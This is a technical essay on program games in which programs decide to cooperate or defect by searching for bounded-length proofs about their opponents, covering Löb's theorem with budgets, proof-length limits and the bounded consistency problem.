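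The Lean formalization of program games by Duclaux and colleagues has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models, and is nearly as long as the central seL4 proof. It contains the general theory, including definitions of programs and of S, and theorems about what S can prove for every sufficiently large k. DUPOC(k) searches for proofs that are strings of symbols inside S, each about one opponent. Such a proof, for example that CooperateBot cooperates, may be short, so the length of the formalization does not imply that programs such as DUPOC(k) need budgets of that order.

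### Short programs that are hard to reason about

Matichuk points out that no formula based on size could work for every program, and gives a simple example. A program of a few lines can take positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and check that aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Proving that the check always succeeds means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

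The next program depends on Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes.

```
def Goldbach(opponent):
    n = 4
    while n is the sum of two primes:
        n = n + 2
    return D
```

The program loops until it finds a counterexample to the conjecture, then defects. If the conjecture is false, the program will eventually find one, so proving that it never finishes would prove the conjecture.

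A player that might never act is of little use in a game, but a small change guarantees that the program finishes:

```
def GoldbachUpTo(opponent):
    for each even n from 4 to 10^100:
        if n is not the sum of two primes: return D
    return C
```

Suppose this program does cooperate. S can prove this by checking the even numbers one at a time, which takes an extremely long proof. A reasonably short proof of the whole conjecture in S would also work, but nobody knows whether one exists. So nobody can tell from these four lines whether DUPOC(10⁹) would cooperate with the program.

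A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 shows that such cases are unavoidable. Take any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. "Cooperates with DUPOC(k)" is a property of this kind. To see why no algorithm can decide it, put an arbitrary program P inside another one:

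```
def Wrapper(opponent):
    run P
    return C
```

Wrapper cooperates if P finishes, and never acts if P runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell whether Wrapper cooperates could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every P.

No computable formula based on a program's length, however fast it grows, gives a proof length that is enough for every cooperating program. If a program finishes and returns C, S can always prove this by following the run step by step. Suppose that f(n) symbols were always enough for such a proof when the program has n characters, and that a computer could calculate f. The computer could then decide whether any program cooperates by searching every proof of up to f(n) symbols. If it found a proof of cooperation, the program would cooperate, because S is sound. If it found none, the program would not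 cooperate. Rice proved that no procedure can decide this for every program, so there is no such f.

Even very small programs can be hard to prove things about. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The more states it has, the larger the table. In 2024 the bbchallenge collaboration settled which five-state machines with two symbols eventually halt when they start on a blank tape, and the proof assistant Coq checked the proof. But the collaborators could not determine whether a six-state machine named Antihydra halts, although its table has only twelve entries. The answer depends on a sequence of numbers that mathematicians did not know how to predict.

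For some Turing machines, no amount of effort will produce a proof from the usual axioms of mathematics that they run forever, even though they do. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents one with 7,910 states. It never halts, assuming that a system somewhat stronger than standard set theory is consistent, but neither standard set theory nor the weaker Peano Arithmetic can prove that it never halts. Later researchers built machines of this kind with fewer than 750 states.

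A proof that a program cooperates may have to be long, even if the program always finishes. Consider a program that searches all proofs in S of up to N symbols for a contradiction, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. S is sound, so the program finds no contradiction and cooperates. Proving this in S requires proving that no contradiction of up to N symbols exists. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest such proof grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N. Adding a zero to N makes the program one character longer and multiplies this lower bound by a constant factor, so the length of the proof grows at least exponentially with the length of the program.

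### Long programs that are easy to reason about

Program length can also overstate how hard a proof will be. Matichuk imagines a program with 100,000 lines of extremely complex source code that returns as soon as it starts, so a prover can ignore the rest of the code because it never runs.

The proof can also be easy when every line does run:

```
def LongButPlain(opponent):
    x1 = 1
    x2 = x1 + 1
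    x3 = x2 + x1
    ... (100,000 lines of the same kind)
    return C
```

The goal, that the program returns C, doesn't mention any of the variables, so no assignment changes it. The prover only has to confirm that each line finishes without an error, which takes one short step per line. (A single line in the middle that could return D or loop forever would need separate attention.)

This proof is simple, but if the statement to be proved includes the opponent's full source code, the proof is at least as long as that code. DUPOC(1,000) would then defect against LongButPlain because the proof would exceed its budget. So a program's length can set a minimum for the budget needed, even though no computable function of length gives a maximum.

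### Better predictors than line count

Heiser argues on microkerneldude that the size of the specification matters more to the cost of a proof than the size of the code. His example is a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. A weak specification requires only that the output is in increasing order and has the same length as the input. A function that returned 0, 1, 2 and so on up to that length would satisfy it, whatever numbers it was given. A stronger specification adds that every number in the output also occurs in the input, but that still allows [1, 0, 1] to become [0, 0, 1]. The full specification requires each number to appear equally often in both lists. The code is the same in all three cases, but the proof gets longer each time.

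His figures for complete systems are less clear. Three of them have proofs that people built with interactive proof assistants:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 |

CertiKOS has the shortest specification of the three but four times as much proof as SeKVM. Across these systems, the square of code length fits proof length better than the square of specification length. With only three systems, that could easily be chance, and a line of specification may express much more in one project than in another. The sorting example is better evidence for Heiser's point because only the specification changes.

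In a program game, the statement to prove is always that the opponent cooperates. Although this statement is short, Matichuk's measure counts every definition it depends on, including the procedures the opponent uses to choose its action. His 100,000-line program is small by this measure because only one procedure ever runs. The measure still fails to predict the proof effort for GoldbachUpTo, whose few definitions are all elementary.

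Interaction between a program's parts can also make a proof harder. Ganguly and colleagues describe two sorting programs of almost equal length, 59 and 66 lines. For each, the prover only had to show that the program finishes without an error. It did this for the 59-line program with a 289-line proof, but failed on the 66-line merge sort. The merge sort has eight loops and several position markers whose limits depend on one another, so the prover can't deal with each marker separately.

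Interactions between parts of a program could greatly affect proof effort in bigger programs. If the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, then dividing a system into ten equal, independent parts reduces the effort for each part to a hundredth of the original, and the total to a tenth. Heiser calls this calculation vastly oversimplified, since the parts need their own specifications and someone must prove that they work together. He doubts that dividing the system would help seL4, where almost everything is connected to everything else and much of the work went into global invariants.

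A designer can therefore estimate roughly how much work a proof will take, before anyone attempts it, by counting the invariants it will need and the places in the code that could break each one. TenTests needs one invariant, and each of its ten tests could break it. If each test instead had its own variable and invariant, and every test could change every variable, a proof would have to check a hundred pairs of test and invariant, though the program would not be much longer.

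## Proof budgets that allow for the length of the other program

The text of DUPOC(k) has one branch and no loop, but the program is harder to reason about than it looks because the branch depends on whether a proof exists. When two such programs meet, each searches for a proof about a program that is also searching for a proof, and a designer can't work out the result by counting invariants.

### DUPOC(k) against itself

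Suppose both designers submit DUPOC(k) with the same k. Each copy searches for a proof that the other cooperates. Since the copies are identical, both search for a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k), and they cooperate only if they find one.

Critch and colleagues put this puzzle to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty across several talks, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95 per cent guessed that the search would find no proof and the programs would defect. Most of them reasoned that proving one copy cooperates would require proving that it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which would require proving that the other finds a proof about the first, and so on. They concluded that such a proof would never end, so it couldn't fit into k symbols.

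Both programs are deterministic and always finish, so there is only one outcome, either cooperation or defection, and it depends only on whether S has a proof of at most k symbols. Working down from k to smaller budgets, as one might work backwards through a repeated game, doesn't help, because both copies search up to k and neither runs with a smaller budget.

For large k, S does have such a proof. Both copies find it and cooperate, so each designer gets 2. The proof avoids the regress by using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

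### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ φ for "S proves φ". Write □φ for the sentence, in S's own language of arithmetic, that a proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ

In words, if S can prove that φ would be true if φ had a proof, then S can prove φ itself.

S is sound, meaning that anything it proves is true, so the implication □φ → φ holds for every φ. But the condition requires S to prove the implication, which it usually can't do. For example, if S could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. A sound system can't prove 0 = 1, so S can't prove this implication. Levine points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

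For FairBot, let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs, and its code then makes it cooperate. S can therefore prove □φ → φ from FairBot's code, without assuming that S is sound, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ φ.

Critch and colleagues mention a story by Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work if the patient knows this and reasons in the right way.

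### The version with a budget

FairBot can search for as long as it likes, but DUPOC(k) needs a proof that fits. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Write □[n]φ for the sentence that S has a proof of φ of at most n symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Here p(k) is "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". Suppose that S proves, for all k above some number k₁,

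□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)

where f is an increasing function that a computer can calculate. If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold k₂ such that S proves p(k) for all k above k₂.

How fast f(k) must grow depends on two lengths. The first is the number of symbols needed to apply a general statement to a particular k, which is a multiple of lg k, as with CooperateBot (lg is the logarithm to base 2). The second is E(n), the number of symbols S needs to prove that φ has a proof of n symbols, when such a proof exists. Critch's condition is f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)), which means that f(k) must eventually exceed E(c·lg k) for every constant c. He estimates that E(n) is proportional to n in realistic proof systems, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k. For two copies of DUPOC, f(k) is k, which grows fast enough.

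The proof also needs a function g(k) that grows faster than every multiple of lg k but keeps g(k) + E(g(k)) well below f(k). For example, if E(n) = 9n and f(k) = k, then g(k) = k/20 works, because k/20 + 9k/20 = k/2. In the steps below, c is a constant large enough to cover the bookkeeping.

1. Construct a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Logicians have a standard technique for writing sentences that refer to themselves, much as programmers have quining. S proves the equivalence once for all k, and applying it to one k takes c·lg k symbols.
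2. Suppose for now that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Adding the equivalence turns it into a proof of "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". This proof has at most g(k) + c·lg k symbols.
3. Still supposing that ψ(k) has such a proof, S can check it and so prove that it exists. Call the length of this second proof h(k). It is at most E(g(k)) + c·lg k.
4. Together, the two proofs give a proof of p(k) with at most g(k) + h(k) + c·lg k symbols.
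5. For large k, that total is less than f(k). So p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and by the premise □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k), p(k) is true.
6. Steps 2 to 5 have shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). But this is equivalent to ψ(k), so S has now proved ψ(k). It can do this for all large k at once, in a single proof of some fixed length N.
7. Applying that proof to a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) with N + c·lg k symbols. Once g(k) is larger than this, ψ(k) really does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols. What step 2 only supposed is now true, and p(k) follows.

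For DUPOC(k), f(k) = k, so the proof of p(k) in step 4 fits within the budget. Both copies find a proof and cooperate.

The argument works once k is large enough to satisfy both g(k) + h(k) + c·lg k ≤ f(k) in step 5 and N + c·lg k ≤ g(k) in step 7.

Critch and colleagues use the same theorem to show that two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large. A proof that they will defect makes them defect, so this prediction is also self-fulfilling. With a tiny budget, both copies would find no such proof and cooperate by default, so the larger budget lowers each designer's payoff by 2.

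### Where the programs' code comes in

Most of these steps would be the same for any two programs. The code matters when S proves the premise used in step 5, that the programs cooperate if a short enough proof of cooperation exists. This is easy to prove for DUPOC(k), which searches every proof of up to k symbols and runs `return C` if it finds a proof of cooperation.

Suppose instead that a designer puts the same rule among thousands of lines of interacting branches. S now has to prove that none of those branches stops the program from cooperating after a successful search. The proof of ψ(k) includes this argument, so N gets larger, and k may have to be larger before g(k) exceeds N + c·lg k.

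Suppose again that E(n) = 9n and g(k) = k/20, and that c is 1,000. If N is one million, the argument works once the budget reaches about 20.5 million. If a more complicated program raises N to two million, the budget has to be about 40.5 million, so the budget the argument needs grows almost in proportion to N. These numbers are invented. The theorem gives no numerical threshold, and the link between a program's difficulty and its threshold is an interpretation of the proof. A smaller budget might also be enough, since S might have a shorter proof of cooperation that doesn't use ψ(k).

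The program CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", searches for a proof of at most k characters that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. Critch and colleagues prove that it cooperates with DUPOC(k) when k is large. They take p(k) to be "both programs cooperate", which is slightly different from the statement each program tries to prove. Turning a proof of p(k) into the proofs the two programs need takes a few more lines, totaling d characters. So they choose f(k) = k/2, rounded down. A proof of p(k) that uses at most half the budget leaves enough room for the extra lines once k is above 2d. If the programs' rules were harder to connect to p(k), d would be larger and the premise would hold only from a larger k.

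### How large the threshold might be

The work of checking a proof inside S also affects the threshold. Critch and colleagues assume that it grows linearly with the proof's length, because computers can check realistic formal proofs in linear time. Duclaux and colleagues didn't want to assume this for their own S, so they proved a much weaker bound, that the work of checking a proof of length n is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n. Proving it took about 96,000 lines, well over half of their Lean formalization.

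This is still enough for the theorem. g(k) can be as small as a power of lg k, and raising a power of lg k to the 16th power gives another power of lg k, which k eventually exceeds. But if checking took n¹⁶ symbols and g(k) were (lg k)², step 3 would need (lg k)³² symbols, which stays below k only once k passes 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The true cost may be far lower, since 16 is only a proven upper bound on the degree.

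DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself for all sufficiently large k, but nobody knows whether "sufficiently large" means millions or some absurdly large number. Levine lists this as an open problem: if the premise of Löb's theorem has a proof of k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of its conclusion need? He writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He adds that calculating a threshold for a particular system first requires establishing what he calls internal domination, which presumably means that S itself can prove the inequality in step 5. S needs that inequality to carry out the argument.

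Levine also suggests running a bounded proof search in a weak proof system for pairs of actual programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. One could then see whether this k grows polynomially with the programs' length. The answer probably depends on which programs one picks.

Existing software works out what proof-searching programs do when their budgets are unlimited. Critch and colleagues ask for a theory that tracks proof lengths throughout, so that the software could also report the budget each search needs.

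### Adding an allowance for length

A fixed budget can be too small to fit a long opponent's code. DUPOC(1,000) defects against LongButPlain for this reason alone, since LongButPlain has 100,000 lines. The same thing can happen between two versions of DUPOC. If one has a budget of 1,000 and the other's budget is a random-looking number with 2,000 digits, the second program's text is longer than the first program's budget.

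One remedy is to let the budget grow with the opponent's code:

```
def FlexDUPOC(k)(opponent):
    budget = k + G(length of opponent's source code)
    if S has a proof of at most budget symbols that
       opponent cooperates with FlexDUPOC(k):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

G is an increasing function that the designer chooses. FlexDUPOC(k) is unexploitable for the same reason as DUPOC(k).

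Critch calls a program with parameter k "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever S has a proof of at most k + G(l) symbols that the opponent cooperates with it, where l is the length of the opponent's source code. FlexDUPOC(k) is G-fair by construction. A G-fair program may also cooperate in other cases, so CooperateBot is G-fair for every G. ExactCopy isn't, because it defects against every program with a different text, including those that provably cooperate with it.

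His robust cooperation theorem is about any two G-fair programs, A and B. Suppose that f meets the condition in the bounded version of Löb's theorem, f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)), and that

G(l) > 6·f(2^l)

Then A with parameter m and B with parameter n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both large enough. The two parameters don't have to be equal, and A and B can work in different ways. They can even be written in different programming languages.

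The function f usually grows slowly enough to cancel the 2^l. The opponent's source code has to include its own parameter n, which takes about lg n characters in binary, so l is at least lg n and 2^l is at least n. The condition therefore ensures that the allowance is larger than f(n), even though G depends only on the length of the code.

Suppose that checking a proof takes linear effort, as Critch estimates. Then f(k) = (lg k)² grows fast enough, since it eventually exceeds every multiple of lg k. Substituting 2^l for k gives f(2^l) = l², so the condition becomes

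G(l) > 6l²

An opponent with 1,000 characters of code then gets an allowance of more than 6 million characters, on top of k.

The linear estimate makes a big difference. If checking took n¹⁶ symbols, f(k) would have to grow faster than (lg k)¹⁶. The function (lg k)¹⁷ grows fast enough, but with it the condition would become G(l) > 6l¹⁷.

| Length of opponent's code (l) | Allowance if checking is linear (6l²) | Allowance if checking takes n¹⁶ symbols (6l¹⁷) |
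|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60,000 | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| 1,000 | 6 million | 6 × 10⁵¹ |
| 10,000 | 600 million | 6 × 10⁶⁸ |

The last column is far beyond anything that a computer could search.

### What the allowance pays for

The allowance is large enough for LongButPlain. If its 100,000 lines have 15 characters each, the code has 1.5 million characters and the allowance is 13.5 trillion symbols. The proof takes about one step per line. Even if every step repeated the entire source code, the proof would have about 150 billion symbols, or about 1% of the allowance. FlexDUPOC(k) therefore cooperates with LongButPlain even when k is very small.

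Allowing for length works less well when the difficulty of the proof grows faster than the length of the program. For example, a program's tests may interact so badly that no invariant shortens the proof, and may be too slow to trace, so the prover has to consider both results of each. If each test adds 50 characters of code, the allowance for n tests is 15,000n² symbols, while the number of paths is 2ⁿ. With 22 tests, the allowance is 7.3 million symbols for 4.2 million paths. With 23, it is 7.9 million symbols for 8.4 million paths, which is less than one symbol per path. Beyond that point, k has to cover the shortfall, which roughly doubles with each further test.

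GoldbachUpTo is a more extreme case. It has about 130 characters, which gives an allowance of roughly 100,000 symbols. Unless there is a shortcut, the proof has to check about 5 × 10⁹⁹ even numbers. Changing the limit in the code from 10^100 to 10^1000 adds one character, which raises the allowance by about 1,600 symbols but multiplies the quantity of numbers to check by 10⁹⁰⁰.

Even a G that grows much faster than 6l² can't solve the problem completely. FlexDUPOC has to compute G, and for any computable G, some cooperating programs have no proof that fits within the budget.

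The allowance also depends on the length of the whole text, including comments. A designer could pad a program of 1,000 characters with 9,000 characters of comments and raise its allowance from 6 million symbols to 600 million. The comments also lengthen the statement to be proved, which offsets some of the gain. But if every step of the proof repeats the source code, each step gets ten times longer while the allowance gets a hundred times larger, leaving room for ten times as many steps. Plain DUPOC(k) gives designers no reason to pad their programs, since a longer text lengthens the statement without raising the allowance.

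This is consistent with a theorem that covers every pair of G-fair programs, because the theorem allows each pair its own threshold. Suppose a designer puts GoldbachUpTo's loop in front of FlexDUPOC(k), so that the program defects if it finds a counterexample below 10¹⁰⁰ and otherwise runs as usual. If there is no such counterexample, the new program is G-fair, and S can prove that there is none by checking every number. The theorem then guarantees that two copies cooperate once their parameters are large enough. But if no shorter proof exists, the parameters may have to exceed 10⁹⁹. A designer can write down a parameter of that size in about 330 binary digits, but nobody could run the proof search.

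Critch and colleagues note that opponents written in "spaghetti code" may miss out on cooperation with DUPOC. An allowance for length helps a program that is merely long, but a tangled one still depends on the other side having chosen a large k.

Finally, the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies only if S can prove that the programs are G-fair, not merely if they behave that way. CUPOD(k) cooperates with every opponent that provably cooperates with it, because S is sound and so can't also prove that the opponent defects. But S can't prove this for all k at once, because it would then prove its own consistency. CUPOD(k) cooperates only when its search for a proof of defection fails, and the other program would need a proof of that failure.

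## Why a test that fails can hide a program's cooperation

CUPOD(k) is not the only program whose cooperation depends on a failed search. Adding one conditional to CooperateBot produces another, which Duclaux and colleagues call CupodTrollBot:

```
def CupodTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    if S has a proof of at most k symbols that
       opponent is CUPOD(k):
        return D
    else:
        return C
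```

CupodTrollBot(k) defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent's source code is exactly that of CUPOD(k), which requires k to be large enough. It cooperates with every other program, including DUPOC(k). The statement "DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k)" is false, so a sound system cannot prove it, and the proof search fails at every k.

DUPOC(k) cooperates in return only if S has a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with it. CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates only when its search fails, so this proof has to show that some other statement has no proof of at most k symbols.

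Nobody knows whether such a proof fits. If it does, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2. If it doesn't, DUPOC(k) defects, so its designer gets 3 and CupodTrollBot's designer gets −1.

The search fails because the statement is false and S proves only true statements. S can't use this short argument, because it would have to prove its own soundness, and therefore its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A proof in S that the search fails needs a different argument.

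### Some failures take more than k symbols to prove

Suppose that, whenever a search with budget k fails, S could prove within k symbols what the searching program then does. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is impossible. They use a program called AntiBot, which defects exactly when it finds no proof that it defects:

```
def AntiBot(k)(opponent):
    if S has a proof of at most k symbols that
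       AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Let AntiBot(k) play against a copy of itself.

1. Suppose S has a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot(k) defects. The search finds it, so AntiBot(k) cooperates. But S is sound, so AntiBot(k) defects. It can't do both, so S has no such proof.
2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot(k) defects.
3. By the supposition, S can prove within k symbols that AntiBot(k) defects. Step 1 has just ruled this out, so the supposition is false.

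S does have a longer proof that AntiBot(k) defects, as it does for the action of any program that finishes, but the argument doesn't show how much longer. The argument also doesn't settle the match between DUPOC(k) and CupodTrollBot(k). It works for AntiBot(k) because AntiBot(k) searches for a proof about its own action and then does the opposite, so a successful search would lead to a contradiction. CupodTrollBot(k) only searches for a proof about its opponent's text.

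### The link to consistency

Con_S(n) is the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". From a contradiction, S can derive any statement in a few more lines. So if Con_S(n) were false for an n slightly less than k, S would also have a proof of at most k symbols that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k), and CupodTrollBot(k) would defect. A proof that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k) is therefore almost a proof of Con_S(n) for that n.

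Duclaux and colleagues work out what "almost" costs. If S has a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k), then for large k it also has a proof of

Con_S(k − O(log k)) with at most k + O(log² k) symbols,

where O(log k) stands for some constant multiple of log k. The corrections arise because the extra lines have to write out the number k. They are small: for k = 10⁹, the logarithm to base 2 is about 30 and its square about 900.

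So DUPOC(10⁹) can cooperate with CupodTrollBot(10⁹) only if S can prove, in about a billion symbols, that S has no proof of a contradiction about a billion symbols long. The bounded consistency problem, as Duclaux and colleagues call it, is whether S can prove Con_S(n) in about n symbols, and they know of no answer.

### How long a proof of Con_S(n) has to be

S can't prove Con_S(n) for all n at once, because that would prove its own consistency. For any particular n, S can prove Con_S(n) by checking the possible proofs one by one, but the number of proofs to check is exponential in n (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*).

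Much shorter proofs exist. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, recounts that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether such statements have proofs of polynomial length, meaning at most some fixed power of n. The answer turned out to be yes. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives this result for Peano Arithmetic, and it should carry over to S, which extends Peano Arithmetic only slightly.

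*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) attributes the saving to a partial truth predicate, a formula that defines truth for a limited class of sentences. S can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can for those of at most n symbols, and a proof of n symbols contains no longer ones. S can then prove that the axioms among them are true and that each rule leads from true lines to true lines. A contradiction isn't true, so no proof of n symbols ends in one. This is the one-line English argument, restricted to short sentences so that S can carry it out.

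Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound, n^ε symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0, comes from a sentence asserting that it has no proof of at most k symbols. "AntiBot(k) defects against itself" is such a sentence, because AntiBot(k) defects against itself exactly when S has no proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects.

Suppose again that S needs 9n symbols to check a proof of n symbols. If S had a proof of k symbols that AntiBot(k) defects, it could check that proof and conclude that AntiBot(k) cooperates. The two proofs together would give a contradiction of about 10k symbols. So Con_S(10k) implies that AntiBot(k) defects, and S can prove this implication in a few lines. But proving that AntiBot(k) defects takes more than k symbols, so proving Con_S(10k) must take nearly k symbols or more. This gives a lower bound of about n/10 symbols for proving Con_S(n). If checking takes n¹⁶ symbols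 instead, the same steps give a bound of only about n^(1/16), which is less than 4 when n is a billion.

Pudlák reports sharper results for proof systems with an extra rule for naming an object once its existence has been proved. The lower bound rises to a constant multiple of n/log² n, and a broad class of theories with finitely many axioms has an upper bound proportional to n. Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms (one induction axiom for each formula), so this upper bound doesn't cover S.

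Even a linear bound for S might not settle the match, because the result depends on the constant:

| Shortest proof of Con_S(n), roughly | Symbols when n = 10⁹ | DUPOC(10⁹), CupodTrollBot(10⁹) |
|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 100 million | C, C |
| n | 1 billion | Too close to tell |
| 10n | 10 billion | D, C |
| n² | 10¹⁸ | D, C |

The bottom two rows follow from the result of Duclaux and colleagues, but the top row is an inference. S has a short proof that the texts of DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) differ, so a k-symbol proof that they are the same would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. If S can rule out such a contradiction in far fewer than k symbols, DUPOC(k) has room for the rest of the argument. Logicians usually treat n/10 and 10n as the same rate of growth, but here they lead to different outcomes.

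Duclaux and colleagues give every program in a match the same budget. If DUPOC's budget is larger than its opponent's, the polynomial upper bound should be enough. For example, if Con_S(n) has a proof of n² symbols, a DUPOC with a budget somewhat above 100 million should cooperate with CupodTrollBot(10,000). FlexDUPOC's allowance for the length of the opponent's code helps much less, for the same reason as with GoldbachUpTo: giving CupodTrollBot a much larger budget barely lengthens its code.

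### The same test without a proof search

CupodTrollBot could find out whether its opponent is CUPOD(k) by comparing the two texts:

```
def TextTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    if source code of opponent == source code of CUPOD(k):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

For large k, TextTrollBot(k) takes the same action as CupodTrollBot(k) against every opponent, and both have one conditional and no loop. But DUPOC(k) should cooperate with TextTrollBot(k). To prove that TextTrollBot's test fails, a proof in S only has to identify one place where the text of DUPOC(k) differs from that of CUPOD(k), such as the first letter of the name. The proof may have to include both texts, but they are short, and raising k lengthens them only by the extra digits of k. So for large k the proof fits and both programs cooperate. This is an inference from how a text comparison works, since Duclaux and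 colleagues don't analyse TextTrollBot.

The difficulty of CupodTrollBot therefore depends on how S can show that the test came out negative, not on the number of lines. A proof can show that two texts differ by pointing to a mismatch, but a failed proof search leaves nothing to point to, and tracing it step by step would take far too long.

The search can also be somewhere other than in the program's own code. Duclaux and colleagues include two programs that run their opponent against a third program and contain no proof search:

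```
def TitForTatBot(opponent):
    run opponent against CooperateBot
    return the same action

def DBot(opponent):
    run opponent against DefectBot
    return the opposite action
```

When k is large, TitForTatBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) because DUPOC(k) cooperates with CooperateBot, and DBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) because DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot.

DUPOC(k) can prove that TitForTatBot cooperates, so the two programs cooperate with each other. For this proof, DUPOC(k) has to show that its own search succeeds against CooperateBot, which can be done in S by writing out the proof that the search finds and checking it. To prove that DBot cooperates, DUPOC(k) has to show that its search fails against DefectBot, and whether that proof fits in k symbols is again tied to the bounded consistency problem.

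Duclaux and colleagues analyze all 78 matches among twelve programs, including each program's match against its own copy, and settle 69. The other nine depend on whether S can prove within the budget that some search fails. All nine involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, the two programs in the set that need a proof before they cooperate. Unless they state otherwise, they report these nine as if the proofs don't fit within the budget. They call this a convention and repeat their main analyses under the opposite assumption.

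One of the nine, CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), depends on two separate proof searches. If CIMCIC(k) finds a proof that its own cooperation implies CUPOD(k)'s, both cooperate. If it doesn't, CIMCIC(k) defects. CUPOD(k) then defects too if it finds a proof that CIMCIC(k) defects, and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues had listed the same three possible outcomes but couldn't determine which one occurs. The newer work connects each search to the bounded consistency problem, but it doesn't rule out any of the three.

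### PrudentBot's second test

FairBot and DUPOC(k) cooperate with CooperateBot, which earns their designers 2 when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. It cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
       and PA+1 proves that opponent defects against DefectBot:
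        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, and PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent. Neither proof search has a limit. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so it fails the test about DefectBot and PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but PA can't prove it. FairBot defects because it fails to find a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, and if PA could prove that any statement has no proof in PA, it would prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove it as follows:

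1. PA proves that DefectBot defects.
2. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent, which the added axiom rules out.
3. So FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and it defects.

The same steps show that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues use Löb's theorem to prove that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot. They note that a version using the same system for both tests would not cooperate with itself.

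FairBot searches only for proofs in PA, but it can still prove that PrudentBot cooperates with it. PA doesn't have to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, only that PA+1 proves this, which PA can do by checking the PA+1 proof.

Barasz and colleagues expected their results to hold for programs with finite budgets too, given suitable parameters. Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing results in logic were enough, and asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues answer yes by defining PrudentBot(k), which cooperates if S has two proofs of at most k symbols each, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

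For large k, the bounded PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, as intended. Whether it cooperates with DUPOC(k) or with its own copy depends on the bounded consistency problem, since both opponents defect against DefectBot only because a proof search fails. If the required proofs fit within the length limit, both programs in each pairing cooperate and their designers get 2 each; otherwise both defect and their designers get 0. So a bounded PrudentBot exists, but nobody knows whether this one cooperates with itself as the original does.

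Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". That is true if every search must use S, as in their framework. But a designer could presumably follow Barasz and colleagues more closely and let the test about DefectBot search in S plus an axiom that S is consistent. That axiom gives Con_S(n) for every n at once, so applying it to a particular n takes only a multiple of log n symbols. The proof that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot would then fit easily within the budget when k is large. This is only a sketch, and the rest of the argument would still have to be checked with its proof lengths. The change would also help only when the search that has to fail uses the weaker system. If both programs searched in the stronger one, the original problem would return.

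### DUPOC(k) against CUPOD(k)

To cooperate with CUPOD(k), DUPOC(k) also needs a proof that CUPOD(k)'s search fails. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates, but left this as an open problem. They noted that the programs' apparent symmetry suggests they take opposite actions but doesn't prove it, because exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker that both use.

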